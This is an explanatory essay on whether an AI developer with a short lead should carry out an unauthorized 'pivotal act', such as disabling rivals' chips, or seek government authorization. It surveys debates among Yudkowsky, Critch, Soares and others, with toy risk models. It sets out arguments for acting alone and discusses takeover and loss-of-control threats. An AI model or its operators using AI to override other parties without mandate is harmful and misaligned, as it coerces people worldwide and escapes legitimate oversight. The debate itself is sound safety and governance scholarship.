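# Whether Insisting on Legitimate Authorization Raises the Risk of AI Catastrophe

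## The question and its background

Some researchers expect AI systems to become so capable that a single one could cause a global catastrophe, either because its developers lose control of it or because someone uses it as a weapon. Once one laboratory can build a system, others usually can soon afterwards, so one careful developer would not end the danger. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would. Some hold that a small group may have to use its own advanced AI to stop everyone else from building such systems, quickly and without waiting for permission. Others hold that such an act, or even a known plan for it, would set off races, fear and retaliation, making catastrophe more likely.

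Suppose a company has built an AI system six months before any competitor can. Its engineers believe that the system could stop every rival from training a dangerous one, for instance by disabling the specialised chips in other firms' data centres, and that it would do nothing else. They can give the order tonight, or they can first show one or more governments what they have and ask for permission. The governments might refuse or take months to answer, and the more people the engineers tell, the sooner their rivals will hear of it. If the engineers act without asking, they will have attacked the property of firms and states around the world on their own judgement.

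The six months are this developer's lead, the time between the first actor reaching a capability and the next actor reaching it. The figure is invented, but it lies within a range mentioned in an online debate between two AI risk researchers (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed there that, at best, the world would have between three months and two years in which only a very few actors had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

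### The acute risk period and what counts as pivotal

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The concept is central to the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period to work out what that future should be, so the acute risk period had to end first. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for a project to use an early, deliberately limited AGI to develop protective technology.

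That project would need a lead long enough to spend a good deal of time on safety. MIRI's other requirements included secrecy, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. MIRI left open whether the developer would be a small start-up or a large multinational collaboration, but it did not require outside permission. This matters in the imaginary case because a developer that stops to ask for permission may use up the months it had meant for safety work.

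A pivotal act is a single action by one actor, using powerful AI, that is large enough to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky wrote an entry on the term for Arbital, a reference website for AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). That entry, *Pivotal act*, defines the term differently, currently applying it to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should not stretch it. Yudkowsky worried that researchers who found the important problems too hard would argue that an easier one was relevant too. For example, a grant applicant with a paper on unemployed truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each claim might be true, but the paper would still be one small input among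 thousands.

The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. Someone deals until an ace turns up. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a disastrous one. A card that raised the share of red aces left in the deck from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal. By this standard, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal, but preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence is. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

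The word at first covered world-ending events as well as world-saving ones. By late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to the world-saving kind, and the entry was revised that November to match. The definition quoted above comes from that revision. Other people used the term more loosely. A 2022 post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were applying it to anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reply allowed that a delay could qualify if somebody also had a plan that the extra years would let them finish. Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of possible actions and tempts people towards heroic ones. The original poster had some sympathy with this, but answered that people who dislike the concept should leave it alone rather than dilute it.

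The term also came to suggest a lone actor using force, and this change matters more for the question of permission. Arbital's definition requires neither. One of its examples is an AI that emulates fifty human researchers on computers at ten thousand times human speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. That would transform the situation without interfering with a rival's property, and few people would demand an international mandate for it.

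The argument arises from acts that one group imposes on others. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) describes plans to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly", by methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or norms of public communication. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, listed hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck hardware, flooding the media with machine-written campaigns, and making plain threats. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky gave his usual example of such an act, self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He meant it to show how powerful an act would need to be and how far it would be from ordinary politics. He said that he had a different and more manageable act in mind, but did not say what it was.

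### Acts, processes and permission

A pivotal process reaches the same result as a pivotal act, but through separate steps by many states, companies and institutions. Both the term and the standard example, an "AI immune system" for the internet, come from Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In the example, networks everywhere become far more secure, and distributed electromagnetic-pulse emitters can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world, and a pivotal process if one group of companies designed the emitters, several states installed them in their own territory and others secured the networks. Critch asked readers to assume that the scheme would be sufficient so that they could concentrate on how it came about. He did not claim that it would be sufficient as it stood.

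Whether an act or a process is authorized doesn't depend on how many actors are involved. Our imaginary developer could carry out a single act on the orders of an international body. Five companies could each do part of the work without asking anyone, which would be a process of a kind but would have no mandate.

Authorization is permission from a body that those affected widely accept as entitled to give it. An unauthorized act is a pivotal act carried out without such permission, whatever the motive. Because acceptance can be more or less widespread, authorization is a matter of degree.

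At the lowest grade there is no legitimate authorization. The company's executives decide, perhaps with their board's consent, but foreign competitors do not accept that a board is entitled to switch off their computers. Heads of AI companies have conceded the general point. In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He answered that no one had, according to HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*.

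The next grade is the consent of one government, most likely the developer's own. Rivals in the same country then face an order from an authority they already recognise, and they can challenge it in court. Rivals abroad face something closer to an attack by a foreign state, and would probably call it unauthorized too. In a September 2026 CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei raised the related worry that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint governance by a combination of elected governments, but added that this would be "the work of years", which is longer than the developer's six-month lead.

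Such a combination is a coalition, the third grade. It represents more of the people affected, although the states outside it may include those whose laboratories it means to stop. A treaty body ranks higher because its members have agreed to be bound before they know whose laboratory a decision will affect. The highest grade is broad public consent. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI companies, requires this consent and applies the requirement earlier than most people in this debate do. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build such a technology at all. On that view, the developer in the example already lacked a mandate when it started training.

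These grades do not form a strict ranking. An informal bargain between the two governments whose companies lead the field might do more to make an act acceptable, at least to those able to retaliate, than a vote by a treaty body that one of them never joined. The timing of permission also matters. Advance authorization is permission given before an emergency to a named body, for stated actions under stated conditions. A developer covered by it would not have to negotiate for permission during the emergency, but it would still have to show that the conditions had arisen, which may be hard.

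### Wrong, dangerous, or both

People who object to unauthorized action often claim both that it is wrong, because it coerces people who had no say, and that it is dangerous, because it raises the probability of catastrophe. Either claim could be true without the other. A developer might wrong many people by acting without authorization and save their lives by doing so, or it might obtain every authorization it needs and then lose control of its system.

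The word "legitimate" makes it hard to separate questions about authorization from questions about consequences. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is mostly about consequences, but its first version contrasted forcible plans with "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a reader objected. The reader gave the example of a COVID test developed in 2020. One could say that the test does not work, that it has bad side effects, or that the regulator has not approved it, but the reader argued that saying it "isn't legitimate" combines these complaints as though each implied the rest. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback so far and rewrote the sentence without the word.

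In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued from the opposite side but also kept the moral claim separate from the claim about danger. He thought it morally imperative that no small group decide what the long-run future looks like, but also that a small group would probably have to act if anyone was to survive. Whether insisting on authorization makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends only on the claim about danger. Someone who believes that nothing could justify an unauthorized act can still want to know the consequences of refusing to commit one.

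The developer can err by acting when it should not or by waiting too long. If it acts, its rivals may turn out to have been years behind rather than months, the system may do something its engineers did not foresee, or a government might have agreed within the week. The developer may also face backlash, meaning resistance, retaliation or withdrawn cooperation provoked by an act or by the known intention to commit it. If it waits for permission, then in the fifth month, while ministries are still deliberating, a competitor or a thief with a stolen copy could train the system that nobody can stop. Acting wrongly may also be hard to recognise afterwards, because if the world survives, an act that prevented a catastrophe could look much the same as one that was never needed.

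Which error is larger depends on two quantities. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per month while nobody has done anything decisive. The residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after the developer has taken a given course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard rate is 1 per cent a month and that asking for permission takes three months. Waiting then adds about three percentage points of risk. Permission may lower the residual risk because fewer people resist the result or because outsiders catch a flaw in the plan. The developer should ask if the reduction is clearly more than three points, but waiting is a mistake if it is less. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a month, the same wait adds about 27 points, so permission would have to lower the residual risk by more than that. Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about these two numbers,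 which nobody has measured.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital dates from 2015, but the term found a wider audience only after MIRI published its 2021 conversations. The main steps since then are these:

- 5 September 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky held their dialogue, in which Yudkowsky said that somebody would have to "flip the gameboard"; the transcript appeared that November.
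- 19 April 2022: Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, against laboratories that plan to shut down the others by force.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, in which he denied that any weak and safe act would be enough.
- 17 June 2022: Critch followed with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, on spreading the work over many institutions.
- 8 October 2022: Soares published his post on acting without settling the future for everyone else.
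- 2023: MIRI turned towards an international agreement to halt progress to smarter-than-human AI, a change that MIRI (2024) explained by a new hope that governments might act.
- September 2026: Amodei wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that society must have a say in how people use AI, and spoke to CBS about joint governance.
- November 2026: Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said publicly that people should keep control of their future, and on 25 November Amodei defended democratic oversight of AI in a long post, as NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?* reported.

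The November exchange began with a slightly different question. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, the news site Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually have to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems, and Amodei was denying that he wanted this. None of the three executives was discussing a company that disables its rivals overnight. But Amodei also argued that governments, society, companies and individuals should share decisions about how much autonomy AI systems get, rather than leave them to a single decision-maker. A developer that ordered its rivals disabled would be making one of the largest of those decisions alone.

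## The case for acting without waiting

Yudkowsky made the fullest argument that somebody may have to act alone in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. The argument runs through points 4 to 7 of the list and rests on four premises:

1. Capability spreads. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so about two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could do it too.
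2. Restraint by some developers only delays the danger. Weaker actors reach the same point later, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a complete halt across the whole Earth.
3. No weak and safe action is enough. An AI able to stop every other project is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.
4. Every known action that would be enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public will seriously consider. Yudkowsky expected that to stay true.

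He concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act. The premises about spread, restraint and power support an authorized act as much as an unauthorized one. Only the claim about politics rules out asking for authorization, because a group that needs consent for something no politician will discuss is unlikely to get it.

Yudkowsky also explained in the list why he kept using the example of burning all GPUs. He thought it was a poor plan, because nanomachines that had to find chips across the open world would be needlessly hard to align. But he wanted an example he could disown. If somebody was outraged, he could truthfully answer that he did not advocate it and that it was a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He also used the example to test other people's research, by asking how a proposed alignment method could help with a system able to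 shut down every GPU in the world. Often the method turned out to work only on systems too weak to do that. Critch was not sure whether Yudkowsky meant developers to plan for burning all GPUs, and thought readers could take the passage that way. Yudkowsky did believe that somebody would have to do something on nearly that scale.

He also believed that nobody knew how to build an AI that would do it safely. He would have accepted an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and most of the list explains why developers were not on course to reach even that standard. So in 2022 he believed that somebody had to perform the act and that anyone who tried would very probably kill everyone.

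### How well the premises hold

The claim that capability spreads has some support from people who now want a treaty instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team set out a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but policed nobody else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a result that takes $1 billion worth of computation today would take about $110 million worth in two years, even if computation got no cheaper.

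Those figures describe today's models, but the premise is about how quickly others would follow once somebody had a world-ending one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). They add that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Those bottlenecks might slow the spread, and they give governments something to control.

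The claim about restraint is close to a truism when some developers stop and others do not, because the others will eventually succeed. Yudkowsky allowed that a complete worldwide halt would be different, and this exception matters a good deal for what he proposed later. The word "only" is more doubtful, because a delay is valuable if people use it to lower the remaining risk. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but they grant that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race.

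Yudkowsky gave a general reason for the claim that no weak action is enough. If an action were weak enough to be safe, people could carry it out now without AI. They cannot, because other developers oppose them and are about as capable. So anyone who wants to stop those developers must rely on an AI that finds methods people could not, and nobody can call such an AI safe on the ground that it is weak. He added that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and had not found one.

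This leaves out the middle of the range, where AI is about as good as human experts but much faster and cheaper. A commenter at Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, raised this objection to MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk posted in August 2025. The commenter argued that if such AIs existed for several years before far stronger ones, developers could study them for signs of misalignment and use them to do alignment research and guard against their successors. The commenter thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

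A defender of MIRI's position replied by comparing AI to a growing dragon. Its owners can practice handling it while it is small, but however slowly it grows, one day it will be strong enough to burn the city, and their methods have to work the first time they are used on a dragon that strong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks gradual progress removes the danger. It doesn't show that the practice is useless, though, and the disagreement is about how much the practice helps. If the commenter is right, many modest steps might achieve what Yudkowsky thought only one enormous step could.

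Of Yudkowsky's forecasts, the one about politics has turned out to be the least accurate. By January 2024 MIRI was reporting that ChatGPT's release had changed what many groups, including policymakers, were willing to discuss. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe. Even so, Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

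Governments may also change their minds too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that new institutions or treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. A developer with a six-month lead could not expect to complete such a negotiation in time. The premise may therefore still hold when the engineers have to decide, even if it proves false over ten years. However, the premise concerns what politicians will openly consider in ordinary times. A head of government shown a working system might approve something that no legislature would have debated a year earlier.

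### Two senses of "safer"

In June 2022, Critch argued that spreading the work over many institutions was safer than leaving it to one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. A regulator who holds back a medical test in an epidemic prevents any harm the test might do, but more people may die for lack of it. He argued that red tape likewise makes an AGI project less likely to cause a disaster, if only by slowing the project until it no longer matters, but somebody else may then cause the disaster instead.

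Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field but objected to slowing one particular project while it was building and deploying its AGI. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless some pivotal act or process came first, and he expected the careful projects to be much slower than the careless ones. Any unnecessary step would then hurt the most careful group, which might fail to finish in time or might cut corners on safety because it knew it had less time.

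The total risk of catastrophe is *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*b*, where *q* is the chance that the careful developer causes a catastrophe itself, *s* is the chance that it ends the danger if it doesn't cause one, and *b* is the chance that somebody else causes one if the danger continues. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that asking for permission halves the developer's own risk because outsiders catch mistakes, but also halves its chance of finishing in time.

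| | Acts tonight | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer causes a catastrophe (*q*) | 20% | 10% |
| Developer ends the danger, if it causes no catastrophe (*s*) | 80% | 40% |
| Total risk if *b* is 90% | 34% | 59% |
| Total risk if *b* is 20% | 23% | 21% |

Asking makes the developer less likely to cause harm in both cases, but it reduces the overall risk to the world only when the danger from everyone else is fairly low, which in this example means below about 26 per cent.

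People who study the question fall on both sides of that line. In *The Problem*, MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent unless governments take aggressive action soon. The commenter from Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts think AI has around a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. These figures are all judgements, and none is exactly *b*. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unproven because it depends on open questions. Bensinger's argument is hard to resist for somebody who shares MIRI's estimate, but the same reasoning favours asking if the chance is 10 per cent.

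Bensinger's argument also depends on the word "unnecessary". He did not want projects to rush into a half-baked plan, and said that their first duty was to avoid destroying the world themselves. An outside review that found a fatal flaw would be necessary by his own standard, but the developer can't know beforehand whether a review will find one.

He also objected to treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss. He thought one would very likely be necessary, and that people who had argued about it openly for years would do it better than people who improvised at the last minute. This is a reason to plan early, but Critch objected largely to the effects of such planning on everyone else.

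### Whether acting alone is easier

In the comments on Critch's April 2022 post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that planning to act alone would cause problems. But he said Critch had only listed them without asking the main question, whether they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective plan together. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for how other players react to the intention.

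Wentworth offered no calculation, but multiple orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100. Even if a unilateral act were certain to succeed, a joint one would therefore have at most a 1 per cent chance. If acting alone succeeds one time in ten, acting together succeeds at most one time in a thousand. The comparison thus rests mostly on a very low estimate of what governments can do. His evidence for it was that they had not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. One such failure is a reason for pessimism, but it hardly supports an estimate of 1 per cent or less.

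Other commenters doubted that acting alone would be easy. One wrote that a team that destroyed the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government, and that it would need an AI able to defeat every army in order to survive and stop people from rebuilding the GPUs. The team might have to become the world's government, which seemed no easier than persuading the existing ones. Another commenter expected the nearest state to seize the project as soon as the team revealed what it had.

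*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a far stronger actor, the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had wanted the country to reach superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. According to the paper, he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war before then. If that assumption is doubtful for the United States, a company with no army can hardly rely on it. Wentworth said he had allowed for such reactions, but without a calculation, readers cannot tell how much weight he gave them. Another commenter said that all of Critch's points seemed true to some degree and that nobody had yet worked out how they balanced.

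The thread also includes an analogy for the harm caused by waiting for permission. Suppose somebody could release a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. Regulators would need at least ten years to approve it, and people would keep dying in the meantime, so the commenter thought it obviously right to release the virus at once. The analogy assumes that the virus works as advertised, but a developer lacks that assurance about its AI, and getting it is one of the main reasons for showing the system to outsiders.

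A commenter in the same thread took a more moderate position that closely fits the imaginary developer. The commenter agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea, but thought that well-meaning people who found themselves able to commit one should go ahead. The commenter reasoned that if you can disable every competing project, AI has advanced far enough that others are probably close behind, and existing regulation that was too weak to stop you is probably too weak to stop them. The commenter did not think such a norm would speed up a race, because people who want to seize power will ignore norms anyway, and people with good intentions should be just as content to see another well-meaning group get there first.

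Two replies weakened the part about evidence. The first was that a developer that reasoned well would have noticed how close AGI was long before it had the finished system. The second was that disabling rivals might take only a month's work finding flaws in common software, like those exploited by Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Such an attack would be little evidence of how fast AI was advancing. The commenter accepted that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, but saw this as an ordinary weighing of pros and cons, and asked why teams would tend to err in one particular direction. The norm also depends on rivals recognising which groups are well-meaning. A government may not see a company as well-meaning if it hears that the company is prepared to disable everyone's computers if it ever can.

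### Giving the future back

Even a successful act would leave a few people with enormous power. Soares answered the charge of usurpation by arguing that the group should use that power only to make the world stable enough that nobody can destroy it with AI. With the time pressure gone, it should pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He did not want that process to lock in the values of the group, of any nation or even of everyone alive today, which he compared to letting the Romans lock in their morals 2,000 years ago. For the same reason, he rejected an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future.

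Soares gave several reasons for expecting the handover to go well. Science has a good record on hard problems, and people would have as long as they needed. Alignment researchers had already thought about how to hand over power, and the problem did not seem very tricky to him. Anyone able to solve alignment would have passed a high bar of competence and sanity, which he thought went together with a willingness to give up power. Most people, on reflection, would not want to freeze their present moral opinions, and all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing theirs.

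The record of science bears on whether people could find a good process, not on whether the group would submit to it. The link between technical skill and willingness to give up power is a conjecture, and Soares offered no case of anyone who had held comparable power and let it go. What he knew about his colleagues is real but weak evidence. It describes what a small community professed in 2022, when none of its members had such power and restraint required no sacrifice. A cynic might well have predicted their attitude, though Soares argued otherwise, because people who want others to trust them with power have every reason to sound modest about it. There is also no assurance that the first group to have such a system will consist of people like them.

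Later work by MIRI's own governance team makes this optimism harder to justify. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it could be aligned, control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", and few mechanisms would prevent permanent authoritarian rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that whoever holds power while AI is advancing fastest will be hard to displace later. Whether the group hands everything over therefore depends almost entirely on its members' characters, and Soares named no outside check that would make them do it.

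The two jobs are also harder to separate than Soares suggests. Until the better process is ready, somebody has to keep everyone else from building dangerous AI, which means watching and sometimes overruling every government. If the delay lasts for decades, as the draft treaty allows, the group would claim to have decided nothing while in effect governing much of the world's technology during that time.

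### From a pivotal act to a treaty

The people who made this case have since worked toward the kind of agreement they once thought politically unattainable. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for immediate multinational agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that he felt a small flash of hope when he heard that people outside the industry, on first learning of the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI.

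MIRI changed its strategy that year partly because of its new hope in governments, but also because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In its statement, MIRI still wrote of a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", but it now hoped that governments would carry out that aim.

*The Problem*, written mostly by Bensinger and reviewed by Soares and Yudkowsky, argues against trusting even a careful developer to build an AI smarter than humans, because with present methods the developer would not control the AI and would end up in its power. MIRI concludes there that it is no use for the right people to build it before the wrong people do. In 2022 Bensinger had worried about slowing down the most careful group, but by 2025 he was arguing that, with present methods, that group would kill everyone too.

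The draft treaty followed in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and tracks AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt will fail if it leaves any country out, which keeps the old premises about spread and restraint almost unchanged. The treaty is an attempt to bring about the complete worldwide stop that Yudkowsky had allowed for as an exception in 2022. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI described working out how to halt superintelligence as a main part of its governance work, and MIRI (2026) was still arguing for an international agreement in May of that year.

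Yudkowsky comes closest to a statement on unilateral action in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he posted on 13 April 2026, after somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argued that unlawful violence could not stop AI from destroying the world. Stopping one researcher would leave another to make a different advance a few months later, and ruining one company would leave its competitors to buy the chips. He thought that force could work only if it applied everywhere and people could predict and avoid it, and that only states acting under law could supply such force. Any other kind would scare and offend people, with good reason, and lose the cause its support. He cited the slowing of nuclear proliferation as proof that rival powers can cooperate out of fear, and admitted that politicians had proved more sensible than he once expected.

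One commenter objected that the state is not always the side that uses force predictably. Parliament, for example, went to war with Charles I in the name of rules that the Crown was breaking. Yudkowsky's essay was about people with petrol bombs, and some of his reasons do not apply to a developer with a superhuman system. Attacking one company fails because the others carry on, but disabling every company's chips at once would not fail for that reason. He and MIRI now rule out such an act because they think nobody could control the AI that carried it out.

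That leaves open what someone who really could control it should do. In an online discussion of MIRI's early plans, someone who had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence wrote that no one should build AGI. The signatory added that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one had a way to align it.

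## The case that acting without authorization increases the danger

Critch accepts that somebody may have to stop dangerous AI projects, but in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* he objects to a developer planning to do it by force. Building AGI takes years, during which the developer has to hire people and deal with other institutions. Critch argues that intending all along to shut everyone else down changes how the developer's staff behave and how outsiders treat it, even if it never gets the chance to act.

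### Harm before any act

A project that plans to act without authorization has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and to be bad at working with them in good faith, so those institutions will stop helping. Our imaginary developer would then be less likely to get a security warning from a rival, or protection for its buildings from a government, though it might badly want both. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* extended the point to AI safety researchers, arguing that if many of them advocate pivotal acts, the decision-makers they need to influence will trust all of them less.

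Distrust also grows inside the team. Ten founders may know each other well, but several hundred employees don't, and people keep moving between institutions. A new employee who doubts the plan may sound like an outsider, and colleagues begin to wonder who will defect. Critch presents this mainly as a management problem, but it also affects safety, because people afraid of seeming disloyal are less likely to report a flaw. He added in his June post that a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the chief executive.

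If the team obtains a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves. Critch thinks this would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash. In the earlier formula, the plan raises *q*, the chance that the careful developer itself causes the catastrophe.

*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that a developer planning a pivotal act also turns AGI into a winner-takes-all contest, because whoever comes second loses its influence over the future and the chance to try its own ideas about alignment. Everyone then takes more risks to come first. Critch treats fear as a separate mechanism. Staff who change jobs tell their new colleagues that their old employer is willing to violate other companies' property. Those colleagues may fear being injured if an attack aimed only at hardware goes wrong. They may also fear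 that the attacker will destroy the world by mistake, and hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own.

These claims are all predictions, and Critch gave no example of an organisation that had adopted such a plan and suffered for it. He said that the successful laboratories, among them OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold this philosophy. That fits his view that the plan is a handicap, but a laboratory that held it would have good reason not to say so. One commenter doubted the claim about racing, arguing that developers already have more than enough reasons to race and one more would hardly matter.

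Another commenter thought the developer's original attitude was irrelevant. A developer with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would persuade the developer to carry out a pivotal act or not to, whichever was better. Rivals could foresee this, so they would have no reason to care what the developer had intended. But this argument holds only if the AGI is aligned and rivals believe that it is. It also doesn't address the harm in the years before the AGI exists, which is most of what worries Critch.

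### The gap in the three-step argument

Critch had heard one argument for forcible pivotal acts from dozens of people, and set it out in the April post in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with human values extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
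3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

Some of the people who said such things were joking. They would say that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories, then deny meaning it when pressed. At least a dozen were serious, and told Critch that laboratories had to use force because nobody else would do the job.

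He accepts the first step, and would accept the second if "the group allows" were replaced with "the world allows". Most of his case depends on this change. If only the group can stop the other projects, refusing to use force means letting everyone die, but if other people can stop them too, the group has alternatives. The first two steps show that somebody must prevent unsafe AGI, but not that the developer must do it or that it requires an attack.

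One commenter went further and disputed the second step, suggesting that other projects might be able to continue without killing anyone if the leading project used its safe AI to make people harder to harm. The leading project could supply vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that tried to hurt large numbers of people, or help rivals reach agreements. The commenter later acknowledged that spending time and money on safety might let a less careful project overtake the leader. Critch's argument does not depend on the commenter's view, because he thinks that force is a mistake even if the other projects do have to stop.

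### Showing instead of forcing

Critch's alternative begins well before AGI. A company working towards AGI will probably develop lesser capabilities that surprise people. It can show these capabilities to influential, neutral outsiders who had not thought them possible or worrying, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The company would still contribute advice and infrastructure, but it would no longer do all the work or make every judgement itself. Under this plan, our imaginary developer would have been showing officials its weaker systems long before the night it has to choose.

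One commenter read Critch as comparing two options for an organisation with frightening capabilities close to AGI. Persuading a recognised authority to impose an off-switch on the world's computers may be harder than seizing the authority to do so, but on this reading, Critch claims that the difference is too small to justify the harms of planning a seizure. The commenter added that this would be true of some civilisations and false of others, which seems right.

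The replies raised several doubts about whether demonstrations would work in practice. Self-driving cars and AI that predicts protein shapes had not moved governments to act, so a successful demonstration would have to threaten something much larger, and might then start an arms race. Impressive results also attract money, and one commenter expected the commercial pressure to build more to exceed the pressure to regulate by orders of magnitude. Another was more hopeful that states would act to protect themselves if shown an AI that could plainly overthrow a government, since it would threaten the states themselves, while virus research mainly threatens individuals.

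That last suggestion raises a difficulty for Critch. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* classifies demonstrating a powerful capability and telling competitors to shut down "or else" as a use of force. An official who is shown an AI that could topple the government may take the demonstration as a threat even if the developer makes none. Demonstrating the AI's capability therefore depends on outsiders trusting the developer, and by Critch's own account, a known plan to use force would have destroyed that trust.

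Timing and preparation matter too. A reader of the April post observed that a shock can change politicians' priorities but does not make them wiser. Someone who had met the American drug regulators before COVID-19, with vaccine factories and trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. By the same reasoning, a developer that first approaches a government with an alarming demonstration may alarm officials but achieve little else.

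Wentworth had asked why governments would ban dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research. About a year later, he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for that comment because the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still did not expect a ban.

### Why Critch prefers a process

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* starts from Critch and Yudkowsky's shared view that no weak, safe action by a single actor would be enough. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must take a strong and dangerous action, while Critch concludes that nobody should advocate having a single actor do so, because an action that strong is too dangerous for one actor to take alone.

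Critch gives two reasons for preferring a process. He thinks it would be safer because institutions would carry it out piece by piece rather than everywhere at once. A state that installed a faulty system could warn its neighbours before they copied it, whereas a developer that acted everywhere in one night would get no such warning. He also thinks a process would be easier, although he grants that coordinating many actors is usually harder. It would avoid repeated alarm about a small group planning to transform the world alone, and it would not require staffing a laboratory with people who think like villains. He did want humanity to have emergency tools for shutting down runaway AI, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

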